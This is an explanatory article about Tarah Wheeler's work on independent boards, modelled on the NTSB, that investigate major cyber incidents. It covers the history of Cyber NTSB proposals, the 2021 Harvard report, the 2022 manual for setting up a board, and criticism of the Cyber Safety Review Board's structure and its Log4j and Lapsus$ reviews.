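# Tarah Wheeler on learning from cyber incidents through aviation-style safety boards

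## The aviation model and the calls for a cyber equivalent, 1991 to 2020

Tarah Wheeler is an American security practitioner and policy researcher who argues that an independent board should investigate major cyberattacks much as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. The NTSB is a US federal agency that determines why transport accidents happened and recommends safety changes, but cannot impose them. Security specialists have proposed a similar board for computer networks since 1991, often calling it a "Cyber NTSB". It would gather evidence about serious intrusions, report how the attackers succeeded and what might have stopped them, and leave blame to courts and regulators. The closest the US government came was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which it set up in 2022 and whose members it dismissed in January 2025.

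Wheeler came to the subject from industry. In her résumé, Wheeler (2026) describes herself as a five-time founder, and she has run one of her companies, Red Queen Technologies, since 2012. She was also a senior director of engineering at Symantec's website-security business and, in 2018 and 2019, head of offensive security (deliberately attacking systems to find their weak points) at the software company Splunk. While working in industry, she held policy fellowships at New America from 2017, at Harvard's Belfer Center from 2020 to 2022, and then at the Council on Foreign Relations until 2025. According to Wheeler's *About*, she is now chief security officer at TPO Group, a consulting firm that handles attacks by foreign governments, and a doctoral candidate at Oxford. Her résumé also lists her as a student pilot, with a note that aviation safety informs her research on investigation boards.

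### How the NTSB handles an accident

An investigation begins when the aircraft's operator notifies the nearest NTSB office, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure. The operator must then file a written report within ten days. The regulations also require the operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all flight and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody. The operator may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public.

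For a major accident, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" of specialists led by a senior investigator-in-charge. Specialists on rotation must be reachable at any hour. Under NTSB guidance, each specialist heads a working group that covers one part of the investigation: the airframe, the engines, air traffic control, the weather, or human performance, which includes fatigue, training and workload. The groups stay at the scene for a few days to several weeks. Some then continue their work elsewhere, such as the engine group, which watches the manufacturer take the engine apart.

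Most of the people in those groups do not work for the agency. Under what it calls the party system, the agency invites organisations with relevant expertise to join the fact-finding, typically the airline, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the unions. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, has a right to take part. The parties know the machinery far better than any outsider could, and their help lets a small agency handle many cases. The agency's published figures for its yearly caseload differ. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives about 1,200 aviation cases and 60 others, while NTSB's *The Party System* gives about 2,000 and 500.

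Critics worry that a manufacturer taking part in an inquiry will steer it away from its own product. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions the independence of an agency that relies on outside help because it has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. The rules address part of this concern. Parties may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. A party that withholds information can lose its place in the investigation, and one that runs its own internal review must hand over the findings. Most importantly, the parties take no part in the analysis. They help establish the facts, check the factual reports for accuracy, and may submit their own proposed findings for the public docket.

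The NTSB's staff alone work out the sequence of events and draft a report with a "probable cause". For major cases, the report goes to the agency's five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They vote on the cause and the recommendations at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them. The process usually takes one to two years.

An NTSB investigation ends with recommendations, which the board can direct to the FAA, a manufacturer, an airline or a state government. Its staff then follow up on whether the recipient has adopted them, but the board cannot order anyone to do so, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* notes. Even so, policymakers have often backed the recommendations with new regulations, and airlines commonly adopt them voluntarily, according to a cybersecurity scholar writing in The Conversation.

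### Keeping the inquiry apart from regulators and courts

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated the two in 1974. According to an older NTSB explainer, the board is independent because it often has to examine what an agency of the department did. The FAA is one of those agencies. It writes the rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, and any of these may turn out to be part of the cause of an accident. The FAA joins the fact-finding, but the regulations therefore exclude it from the decision on probable cause.

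NTSB proceedings have "no adverse parties", and the agency does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. This no-fault purpose is specific to the NTSB and gives nobody immunity. The rules do not stop the FAA from collecting its own evidence and punishing an airline over the same crash.

The U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a civil action for damages, so a finding of probable cause cannot decide a case. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the investigator's factual report as a separate document, and the NTSB places factual reports in its public docket, where a plaintiff's lawyer can read them.

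Two other features of the NTSB matter to anyone copying its design. Cooperation is compulsory, and investigators can enter property, take records and issue subpoenas, including for personal electronic devices, that a federal court will enforce. The NTSB also does not investigate crimes, so the FBI or local police take the lead if an accident proves to be a criminal act. Read literally, this rule would leave a cyber board very little to investigate, since nearly every intrusion is a crime.

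### Reporting and investigation

Aviation also learns from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics about events such as a misheard instruction or a runway crossed by mistake. NASA staff remove identifying details before a report enters the public database. The FAA generally does not use the reports for enforcement, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported promptly. Accidents and crimes are not protected. NASA's role is important because it has no power over the licences of pilots who report their errors.

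A reporting system of this kind produces different knowledge from an accident investigation. An authority learns from reports that something happened. Ten thousand reports can show that crews keep misreading the same chart, but each is one person's account, which nobody has checked against recorders or other witnesses. Investigators examine a single event to establish how and why it happened, and they can compel unwilling people to provide evidence. Investigations cost far more and cover far fewer cases. Many proposals for a cyber equivalent cited one of these systems as their model but asked for the other.

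### The proposals

*Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a Harvard report (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), traces the idea of a cyber equivalent to *Computers at Risk*, published in 1991 by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council's committee mentioned the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) but recommended a reporting system, a "repository of incident information" for researchers and for security staff who struggled to persuade managers to spend money. Reporting is the part of the idea that came closest to happening, since two public catalogues, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list and the National Vulnerability Database, now track known flaws in software. Neither shows why a particular company left a flaw unrepaired, or why nobody there noticed the intruder.

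For two decades the fuller idea appeared mainly in blogs and books. Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist then at General Electric, described it at some length in a 2006 blog post on a "National Digital Security Board". Two proposals in 2012 made the idea more specific. Neil Robinson of the RAND Corporation argued that companies would share more with an independent third party that had no role in establishing liability, and recommended that it use the party system. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, published a proposal called "The Major Cyberincident Investigations Board". The word "Major" limits the board to the largest cases. Wheeler and her co-authors adopted the board's name in a 2022 manual.

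Knake and colleagues credit the biggest advance to a workshop that the National Science Foundation sponsored in 2014. Its report spent only two pages on the subject but set out the purpose of an investigation. *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity*, a University of Washington literature review by Beyer, Birnbaum and Zech (2018), summarises the design as a deep inquiry that leads to a public account and is separate from both law enforcement and the emergency teams that respond during an attack. This partly solved the crime problem, because the board could work alongside a police inquiry without having to give way to it. The workshop also listed unsolved problems: finding the right experts for each case, getting access to the data, agreeing on common terms, and fitting the board in among the industry groups that already exchanged warnings.

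Access to data was the hardest of these, and the 2016 proposals addressed it in two ways. Rob Knake, a cybersecurity policy specialist who later co-wrote the Harvard report, proposed a federally backed cyber insurance programme whose members would have to allow full investigations and hand over whatever data the investigators needed. Companies would accept scrutiny in return for cover, which would avoid the need for a subpoena but reach only those that signed up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed letting victims share information anonymously and without fear of liability. It modelled this on what it took to be an NTSB rule against using evidence for enforcement, but the aviation rules are less protective than that, because the FAA remains free to build its own case.

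By 2018, proposals for a cyber board dealt more with how cyberattacks differ from crashes. In a short paper for the R Street Institute, Paul Rosenzweig called for "a wholly independent board to determine the probable cause of cyber intrusions", as quoted in R Street's *The NTSB as a model for cybersecurity*. He attached conditions that aviation hardly needs. The board should aim to reduce risk, since no defence is perfect, have a threshold for deciding which attacks to review, and accept that investigators often cannot say who was responsible.

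Scott Shackelford and Austin Brady took up the 2014 workshop's list in a law review article the same year and added a concern about speed. Technology changes so fast that a finding published two years after an incident may concern systems no longer in use. This objection is strong for advice about a particular product but much weaker for failures that outlast any one product, such as a warning that reached the wrong person. The article in The Conversation suggests speeding up forensics and investigating only serious breaches. It also suggests that boards could begin "from the bottom up", with companies forming their own. Such a board would lack the two things that make the NTSB work, independence from the industry and the power to compel cooperation.

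Wheeler's September 2018 article in *Foreign Policy*, "In Cyberwar, There Are No Rules", mainly argued for international rules on cyberwar. Knake and colleagues include it in the history of the Cyber NTSB because it also argued that the absence of competent cybersecurity auditing is a policy issue. Auditors check an organisation's defences before they fail rather than afterwards, but like investigators they need to be competent outsiders with access to the organisation. Calling the absence of auditing a policy issue implies that companies will not arrange this scrutiny by themselves.

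### Why nobody built one

In 2016 Bellovin and Adam Shostack, a security engineer and another co-author of the Harvard report, told a presidential commission on cybersecurity that such calls were frequent but consistently led to nothing. They suggested investigating why. There seems to be no full answer, but Beyer and colleagues come closest, listing seven obstacles that any planner would have to overcome. These obstacles would make a board hard to design, but they are not quite evidence of why Congress never tried to create one.

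Responsibility for federal cybersecurity was spread over so many agencies that it was difficult to show what a new one would add. A presidential directive had already put the FBI and an investigative task force in charge of responding to attacks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology already issued security guidance. The review also found that when advocates wrote about independence, they nearly always meant independence from liability and seldom from other parts of government. This was a gap because the US government conducts surveillance and develops cyberweapons, so a board might have to examine an attack in which a government agency had an interest. Congress dealt with the same problem in 1974 by taking the NTSB out of the Transportation Department, and Beyer and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a cyber board as far as possible from the Pentagon and the intelligence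 agencies.

Volume was another obstacle. They compared the NTSB's few thousand cases a year with Microsoft's reports of up to a million attacks a day. The comparison is loose, because most of those attacks must have been attempts that did no damage, which are closer to near misses than to crashes. A threshold for investigation would exclude most of them, and the presidential directive already defined a "significant" incident. The objection about cost is harder to answer, because nobody could estimate a board's budget without a defined mandate.

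Knake and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. There were always more immediate ways to improve security, and these, along with a flood of new research, "obscured and eclipsed" the need for a system for learning lessons. According to the article in The Conversation, aviation reform followed the deaths of two public figures, the football coach Knute Rockne in a 1931 crash and Senator Bronson Cutting in another in 1935, and the first Air Safety Board was created in 1938. Data breaches were constant and expensive, but they left no wreckage for the public to see, so cybersecurity lacked a similar push for reform.

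The nearest thing to such a crash came in December 2020, when hackers were found to have breached US government agencies and companies by hiding malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russian intelligence. On December 15, two days after the news broke, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Yahoo and then Facebook, called in *The Washington Post* for a Cyber NTSB.

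## The 2021 Harvard report and the 2022 manual for an investigations board

Early in 2021, at hearings on the SolarWinds breach, members of both houses raised aviation's safety systems as a model, and several congressional staffs began drafting bills. This interest encouraged Rob Knake and Adam Shostack to hold a workshop online that they had planned for Washington. Harvard's Belfer Center ran it from March 18 to June 24, with funding from the National Science Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. More than 70 experts took part. The three tracks covered how a board would discover incidents, investigate them, and publish what it learned. A former chair of the NTSB and the director of NASA's reporting system spoke at early sessions, and insurers and lawyers spoke at later ones.

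Wheeler joined the project to help write its report. The principal investigators, Knake and Shostack, thank her in the acknowledgements for "stepping in to assist with the drafting". The report, published in November 2021 under all three names, sets out 24 findings and more than 50 research questions. The three drew the findings from the workshop but do not present them as a consensus of the participants, and they take sole responsibility for the text.

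In May, as the workshop was winding up, President Biden signed an executive order creating the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) within the Department of Homeland Security. Knake and colleagues were writing partly for a board that had been ordered but was not yet operating, and that lacked much of the NTSB's independence.

### Why existing investigations fall short

Participants in the 2014 workshop had said the problem was a lack of reliable data about incidents. Participants in 2021 agreed but thought this diagnosis was incomplete. Security companies already exchange large amounts of data, such as samples of malicious software and the network addresses that attackers use. They seldom know why an attack succeeded, because usually nobody investigates that question.

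Some senior people from the technology industry disagreed, saying they already knew what caused major incidents and how to prevent them. Another participant asked why, then, there were so many different security standards. Participants also argued about a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five breaches. One who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the breaches said that the paper was wrong about that breach and that the real facts were not public.

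Several kinds of investigator already look into breaches, but Knake and colleagues argue that each has a reason to stop early. The victim pays incident responders to remove the intruder, and often hires them through a law firm, which may prefer not to discover too much. Insurers investigate to decide whether to pay a claim, and finding the deeper causes would cost them more. Police gather evidence for a prosecution, and their findings may take years to appear in an indictment. Regulators sometimes investigate further, but rarely share the results widely and may find it hard to criticise their own rules.

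The best evidence for an independent board comes from the security firm FireEye, which investigated itself unusually well but did not publish everything other companies needed to know. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds campaign after looking into a failed attempt to add a device to its login system, and more than 100 employees worked on the case for weeks. The company then publicly explained how the attackers had got in, but not why its other tools had failed to detect them. A firm that sells security has an obvious interest in keeping that private.

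### Finding and choosing incidents

A cyberattack leaves no crash site, so a board would first have to find out that an attack had happened. Electricity companies, defence contractors, telephone carriers and health providers already have to report certain incidents to the government, and a board could use those reports if the law allowed regulators to share them. But many incidents fall outside these rules, including most thefts of intellectual property, and security professionals widely believe that companies avoid reporting even when the law requires it. In 2015 Congress gave companies strong legal protection for sharing information, but disclosures did not increase much. Knake and colleagues conclude that legal protection helps only if companies have to report to receive it.

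They also suggest taking reports from individuals, as aviation does. NASA's form for these reports does not ask where a person works. A cyber board could run a hotline for employees, who often know about problems their company conceals. Years before the SolarWinds breach, one of the company's employees used a 23-page presentation to warn managers about lax security.

A board would then have far too many cases. European authorities received 41,502 breach reports in the second half of 2018 alone. Knake and colleagues suggest thresholds such as a loss of $20 million, which would produce roughly 50 investigations over five years, or the exposure of 10 million people's personal information. Any death or disruption of critical infrastructure might also require an inquiry. These thresholds would exclude some cases that deserve attention, so the board would need some discretion. In 2020, for example,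 blackmailers obtained the records of 40,000 psychotherapy patients from the Finnish company Vastaamo and leaked the session notes of 300 of them, but the number of patients was far below 10 million.

A cyber board could also study trends, as the NTSB did in the early 1990s, when improvements in air safety had begun to level off. It could examine, for example, why companies fail to adopt a defence that experts call easy.

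### Getting the evidence

Knake and colleagues think a board will probably need subpoena power. Companies usually disclose only what the law requires, and when they volunteer more, they leave out whatever reflects badly on them. The SolarWinds attack was so prominent that some of the companies involved might cooperate without a subpoena, but victims of less famous attacks would have little reason to. The NTSB has this power but seldom needs it, because people in aviation share an interest in safe flying. Knake and colleagues hope a cyber board could eventually rely on similar cooperation.

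They would also keep the NTSB's party system, including its rule that parties stay out of the analysis. The system might become unwieldy for an incident like SolarWinds, in which the attackers broke into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies, whereas a crash may have only a few parties. Responsibility for a faulty part is also harder to assign in software. An aircraft supplier must make parts that are fit for purpose, but it is much less clear what the creators of open-source software owe the companies that use it.

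The executive order gave the CSRB 90 days to report on SolarWinds, whereas an NTSB report can take years. Knake and colleagues argue that fast and slow inquiries have different uses. Within days, investigators can tell other organisations which network addresses to look for. It takes much longer to establish which defences worked and which failed, and only then can manufacturers redesign their products. Knake and colleagues also question the common belief that everything in cybersecurity changes quickly, since the basic methods of attack seem to change slowly. They propose that boards publish preliminary findings early and correct them later.

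### What a board would examine and publish

One of the firmest recommendations is that a board should name the products and defences that failed. Companies buy security tools without knowing how well they performed in real attacks, and the makers do not know either. According to one security vendor's analysis, the SolarWinds attackers got past many common products for detecting intruders. A tool can fail because its maker designed it badly or because the customer set it up wrongly, so the board would have to establish which happened.

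Knake and colleagues also want investigators to look for several contributing factors, as aviation investigators do, instead of a single "root cause", since a well-designed system rarely fails for one reason. One technique is to keep asking why. If an attacker exploited a memory error, investigators might find that a programmer wrote a bad line of code because a standard function for copying text is hard to use safely, and that the function has stayed because it appears in so many places. One participant objected that this questioning would always end with advice to rewrite the software in a safer language. Knake and colleagues reply that such advice would be about as useful as telling pilots not to fly in snow, and that a good investigator looks for advice people can follow.

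The same reasoning applies to human error. An employee who processes invoices has to open documents from strangers all day, so a board should ask whether the employer provided a safe way to do it. After an outage at the software company Salesforce in May 2021, an executive publicly blamed an engineer who had sent out a change worldwide. The company's analysis did not explain why the engineer had done it that way.

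Publication would also give the field a reliable history. In 2011 hackers stole secret values behind the login devices sold by the security company RSA, and important facts emerged only a decade later, when non-disclosure agreements expired. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* gives an example from aviation of how such a record can be useful. A United Airlines flight ran out of fuel over Portland in 1978, and the incident led to a new method of training crews to work together.

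Workshop participants disagreed sharply about how much a board should publish. Some wanted most of the analysis kept confidential to protect victims, while others wanted everything public by default. Knake and colleagues favour wide publication, with classified appendices where necessary. They point out that secrecy often protects very little, since an intruder will discover almost immediately, for example, that a company's network has no internal barriers.

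The participants also disagreed about blame. Lawyers tended to think about lawsuits and fines, while engineers tended to think about learning from mistakes. Nobody proposed a system that did both. The executive summary by Knake and colleagues recommends separating fact finding from fault finding so that victims can speak without fear of a penalty. The body of the report is more cautious, and says that whether to emphasize blame or learning is a policy choice that a board's designers should make openly.

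Near misses avoid some of this difficulty, because a company is less likely to be sued when one of its defences has worked, and it has a success to describe. NASA's system receives about 100,000 aviation reports a year, and its staff remove identifying details quickly enough that a court cannot demand them later. Shostack and Bellovin had already helped write a proposal for a cyber version, which Shostack's *Lesson-learning workstream* lists under 2017. Under the proposal, organisations would report voluntarily to a neutral party, perhaps in return for an incentive.

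Before the SolarWinds campaign became public, for example, the security company Palo Alto Networks stopped an intrusion into its own systems. It traced the intrusion to its SolarWinds server but did not investigate how the server had been compromised. Knake and colleagues think that investigating further, or sharing the findings more widely, might have exposed the whole campaign sooner. Further investigation might also have found nothing more, since most companies have no reason to suspect that an attack they have stopped is part of something larger.

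### Advice to the new board and to Congress

Knake and colleagues advised the CSRB to begin with the federal government's failures in the SolarWinds case. The board could not compel companies to cooperate, but the White House could order agencies to do so. The board could ask whether intelligence agencies had detected the campaign and, if so, why nobody had warned the people defending government networks. A frank answer would also give the new board some credibility.

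They recommended that the board's members direct the reviews and leave the investigation to a dedicated staff. Investigating a major incident in one large company's network might take up to a dozen forensics experts several months. They also wanted good writers on the staff, and a public manual like the one that guides NTSB investigators. They suggested that the board borrow powers from regulators until Congress gave it its own. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, might be able to order pipeline companies to cooperate.

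They also advised Congress not to put regulators in charge of investigations, because investigators have to examine the regulators too. A regulator could still use its powers to obtain evidence for a separate board, but the board would then depend on an agency it might need to criticise. They preferred that Congress grant powers to the board directly, sector by sector. They also asked for a near-miss system, a Bureau of Cyber Statistics and incentives for candour, such as limited protection from liability. Investigators would need protection as well, since attackers might target them and their families.

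### The manual

Shostack, Wheeler and Victoria Ontiveros, who had been a researcher on the project, went ahead without waiting for Congress. In June 2022 they published *How to Stand Up a Major Cyber Incident Investigations Board*, a guide for any organisation that wanted to create its own board. It was meant for towns, counties, hospitals and utilities that expect attacks, and for universities and think tanks that might host a board for others. Shostack explains in *Major Cyber Incidents Investigations* that using Bellovin's name for the board avoided confusion with the CSRB.

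The manual divides an investigation into three stages: opening, technical investigation and board review. The final report sets out the sequence of events, the contributing factors and recommendations for improving security. Because organisations often think of creating a board only after an attack, the manual includes advice for starting in the middle of a crisis.

An invented case shows how the stages might work if a board also followed the 2021 report. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, shuts down a county hospital. In the opening stage, the board decides that the attack is serious enough to investigate and asks the hospital, its software supplier and the company that runs its network to help establish the facts. The technical investigators find that a clerk opened a false invoice, that nobody noticed a security tool's alarm among hundreds of others, and that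 the attackers could reach every system from the clerk's computer. In the board review, members who took no part in those events consider the evidence and settle the findings. They might recommend a safer way of opening invoices, fewer false alarms from the tool and internal barriers in the network, since firing the clerk would fix none of these weaknesses.

A local board of this kind would have limited power. The county could order its own staff to cooperate, but probably not the software supplier, unless the supplier's contract with the county required it. The manual makes it easier for willing organisations to learn from an attack, but it does little about unwilling ones, which were the reason Knake and colleagues recommended subpoenas.

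Ontiveros and Wheeler presented the manual at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that August. The abstract of their talk, *No One Is Entitled to Their Own Facts Except in Cybersecurity*, describes eight basic questions about how to run an investigation and separate its facts from opinions. They also offered a "Crisis Sheet" and a "Facts Sheet" for people who receive the manual after an incident has begun. A board's report should at least establish where the attack took place, which technologies or flaws the attackers exploited, whom it harmed and roughly what it cost.

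### How far the aviation comparison holds

Christopher Hart, the former NTSB chair who had addressed the workshop, raised the main objection at Black Hat in 2021. SC Magazine reported him as saying that nearly all the accidents the NTSB investigates are unintentional and that "nobody wants a plane to crash". Cyberattacks are usually deliberate, so someone must look for the culprit while others try to improve defences. Learning from an attack requires openness, but a criminal investigation normally requires secrecy, and Hart knew of no agency that had done both kinds of investigation.

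Knake and colleagues accept that attackers hide, delete evidence and read what defenders publish, but reply that many attackers still use known flaws that already have a fix, and that medicine and finance also make progress against opponents that adapt. This is a good answer for ordinary attacks but a weaker one for skilled spies, who may find another way in after a company fixes the first weakness. Aircraft makers do not have this problem when they replace a faulty part. Some participants wanted investigators to consider which missing defences would have stopped an attack, while others feared that this would lead to speculation. Knake and colleagues leave the question to future research.

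A board could handle the number of incidents, though it would need to be a substantial organisation. The suggested $20 million threshold would produce about ten investigations a year. If each needed a dozen forensics experts for three months, the board would need around 30 of them full-time, plus other staff. Near-miss reports and statistics could cover some of the smaller cases.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. Scott Shackelford, who spoke alongside Hart, said that an airline disaster is much harder to hide than a cyberattack. Mandatory reporting and whistleblowers would help, but a board can only subpoena information about incidents it already knows about.

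Companies also fear that anything they tell a board will help someone sue them. Knake and colleagues propose some legal protection in exchange for candour, but they also want courts and regulators to hold companies responsible for poor security, and they do not say exactly how to balance the two. They describe one attempt to obtain candour without a clear legal promise. In June 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies about the effects of SolarWinds, and Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that those who answered would escape enforcement over certain past failures. Knake and colleagues doubted that any company's lawyers would recommend full disclosure on that basis.

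### Learning without blame, and the remark about jail

Wheeler has also spoken in favour of tougher punishment. In *Security needs to learn from the aviation biz to avoid crashing*, The Register's article about the 2022 talk, she says enforcement will not have the same teeth "until someone has to go to jail for doing it wrong". She was discussing insurance and criminal negligence in an interview before the conference, not the proposal for investigations boards. She thought cyber insurance was mostly good because it pushed companies to improve without strict government enforcement. In the same interview she criticised the habit of firing one employee or a small group after a breach and treating the matter as closed.

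These views are compatible if different institutions do the two jobs, as the NTSB and the FAA do in aviation. Wheeler and her co-authors also wanted to keep accountability in the courts. Imprisoning an executive who knowingly neglected security would be quite different from blaming an engineer for an ordinary mistake, although Wheeler did not say whom she had in mind.

The threat of prison would make a board's work harder. A cyber board with only the NTSB's legal protection, which covers civil suits for damages, could not promise witnesses that its findings would stay out of a criminal trial. Subpoenas would not fully solve this, since American witnesses can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. Like aviation's reporting system, a cyber board could protect honest mistakes but not crimes. Congress would first have to define criminal negligence in cybersecurity clearly enough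 for an engineer to know, before speaking to investigators, whether a mistake was criminal.

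## The Cyber Safety Review Board and Wheeler's case for changing it, 2022 to 2026

President Biden ordered the creation of the CSRB in May 2021. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), the department chartered the board on September 21, 2021. It announced the board in February 2022, and the members first met on February 25, nine months after Biden's order.

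### A part-time board

Under the order (Federal Register, 2021), the members came from both government and industry. The Defense and Justice Departments, the FBI and the National Security Agency each had a seat. So did the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that advises companies and other agencies on security. The secretary of homeland security chose the private members. The first board had 15 people, all senior executives or officials with other full-time jobs. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at Homeland Security, chaired it, and Heather Adkins of Google was his deputy.

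The president or the secretary could give the board a case at any time. The secretary also had to convene it whenever an incident was serious enough for the government to form a multi-agency response team. CISA supplied the staff. The members gathered evidence through voluntary interviews and written requests that people could decline to answer.

The board's design differed from the NTSB's in almost every respect. The staff and budget figures below come from a May 2023 article by Wheeler and Shostack for the Council on Foreign Relations.

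| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order, with renewal every two years |
| Members | Five, full-time; the Senate confirms them | Fifteen, part-time; no Senate vote |
| Staff and budget | About 400 people, $153 million | About five people, $2.8 million |
| Evidence | Subpoenas that a court will enforce | Voluntary cooperation |
| Choice of cases | The agency decides | The president or the secretary decides |
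| Industry's role | Helps establish facts, takes no part in the analysis | Executives sit on the board |
| Recommendations | The aviation regulator must consider them | No agency has to consider them |

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first review concerned Log4j, free software that records what a program is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of other products, so few organisations knew everywhere they were running it. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a new feature with a flaw that let attackers easily take control of a system. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, and someone else made it public before a fix was generally available.

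The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) called the Log4j flaw an "endemic vulnerability" that might remain in systems for a decade or longer. One cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Somewhat to the board's surprise, attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, although nobody collected reliable figures. Many of the 19 recommendations were familiar advice, such as keeping an inventory of software. Others were more ambitious, such as examining a Cyber Safety Reporting System similar to aviation's.

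The speed of the review was a weakness. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a brief from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that the work was closer to responding to an incident than to reviewing one. More than four months after the report came out, CISA disclosed that hackers working for the Iranian government had used the flaw to enter a federal agency's network.

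That October the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) assessed its own performance. More than 80 companies had responded, but some organisations had refused all or part of the board's requests. The members called Log4j an "easy" case for cooperation, because few of those involved were under investigation for their part in it. The review had taken nearly 136 days instead of the 90 that Biden's order allowed, and members had worked in their own time to make up for missing staff. They asked Congress for a permanent statute, a regular budget and limited subpoena power. They also wanted to keep the existing mix of members and let senior officials continue to choose which incidents to review, two features that critics later attacked.

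In August 2023 the board published its second review, on Lapsus$, a criminal group that had attacked a series of large companies. According to CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024), the hackers used fairly simple methods, such as deceiving employees and getting past weaker forms of multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password. They often used one victim's network to reach the next.

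At least one of the ten recommendations had a visible effect. The head of the Federal Communications Commission credited the board when the commission acted against SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. But DFRLab reports that some experts questioned the choice of case because the industry already knew the group well and a government task force already covered it.

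### The missing SolarWinds review

Biden had ordered the board to start with SolarWinds. Silvers said in July 2022 that the White House and the department had together decided that Log4j was a better use of the board's expertise at the time. Commentators suggested other reasons: a SolarWinds review might have exposed poor security in the government itself, or companies might have refused to help a board that could not compel them. Nobody has shown that either reason was decisive.

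Wheeler and Shostack offered another explanation in their Council on Foreign Relations article. Many policymakers believed that the intelligence agencies already knew all they needed to about SolarWinds. The agencies asked policymakers to trust them, saying that more detail would endanger their sources. Wheeler and Shostack objected that officials without technical training may be unable to tell whether an incident is complex or merely described that way. They also cited a new report by journalist Kim Zetter that the Justice Department had detected the hack six months earlier than first disclosed. An independent investigator could have asked what the department did with that knowledge.

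The omission may also have spared Microsoft public embarrassment. ProPublica reported that the company had long known about a flaw connected with the SolarWinds attack and refused to address it, and that a full public account would have been devastating to the company. The hackers abused Microsoft's systems for checking users' identities, and Chinese hackers exploited weaknesses in the same kind of system in 2023. An early review might have pushed Microsoft to improve these systems before the second attack, though no one can know whether the company would have acted in time.

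Wheeler and Shostack suggested that the board begin with older incidents. After several years most non-disclosure agreements have expired, lawsuits have ended, and people who remember the events may be willing to correct the record. They proposed three cases:

- In 2015 Chinese hackers stole the security-clearance forms of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. Eight years later, accounts still differed on who had discovered the theft.
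- Uber concealed a 2016 breach, and a court later convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an investigation. The judge wondered aloud why prosecutors had not charged the chief executive. Wheeler and Shostack thought the trial had left open how the company's internal controls failed.
- In 2017 hackers stole the records of 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to fix a known flaw.

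They got one detail wrong when they said the Equifax flaw was in the same software as Log4j. Equifax was using Apache Struts, a separate program from the same foundation. They also conceded that after so long it might be difficult to establish how the hackers had got in and stayed there. Technical evidence is generally harder to find in old cases, though lawyers and witnesses may be more relaxed.

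### Wheeler's testimony

On January 17, 2024, Wheeler testified before the Senate's homeland security committee, which was considering how to reform the board. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, she asked for a full-time, independent and non-partisan board with more than five staff, including technical specialists who could work beside the victims of an attack. Industry would have a formal but limited role. The board would have subpoena power but rarely use it, and would handle no classified material.

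Wheeler praised the members individually and blamed the way the government had set up the board. If the NTSB worked the same way, she said, the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta would conduct its investigations. Members with demanding jobs elsewhere lacked the time for deep analysis, and they brought their employers' interests to the board's work.

Wheeler had also partly changed her mind about SolarWinds. She had thought the board was wrong to pass it over, but now saw Log4j as a "proof of concept", the small trial that programmers run before attempting something harder. She complained that the board had not moved on to harder cases and seemed to be choosing "only noncontroversial topics everyone already understands the fixes for". She said such a board might have concluded that Senator Bronson Cutting died in 1935 because the pilot flew into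 the ground, and advised pilots not to do that. People needed to know the sequence of failures that led to the crash.

This criticism was a little harsh on the Log4j review, whose members had traced the flaw to 2013 and recommended more support for the volunteers who maintain such software. It was fairer to the Lapsus$ review. John Miller, who testified for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 large companies, also said that the Lapsus$ review seemed to repeat other people's recommendations.

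Wheeler was then running a security company for small businesses, and she wanted reports that would help such firms decide what to fix first. She cited a British report on WannaCry, a 2017 attack that disrupted the country's health service. The report came out within six months and, she said, explained how to defend against a whole class of problems. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about AI, Wheeler said the board could show how attackers and defenders had used it in particular incidents. Her answer did not address failures of AI systems themselves.

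Wheeler now opposed secrecy more firmly than in 2021, when Knake and colleagues accepted classified appendices to a public report. She wanted agencies to declassify information before it reached the board. She argued that if the board left out facts, readers could not follow or trust its analysis. Requiring members to hold security clearances would also exclude many experts.

Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that a board could investigate attacks on national defence without classified information. Wheeler replied that secret intelligence was of little use to a small business repairing its systems weeks later, and that foreign attackers would already know it. Her reply is a good argument about what to publish, but investigators may need secret evidence to find the cause. The board had received intelligence assessments during the Log4j review and wanted regular access to them. If an agency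 refused to declassify its evidence, Wheeler's rule could keep the board away from some of the most serious cases of espionage.

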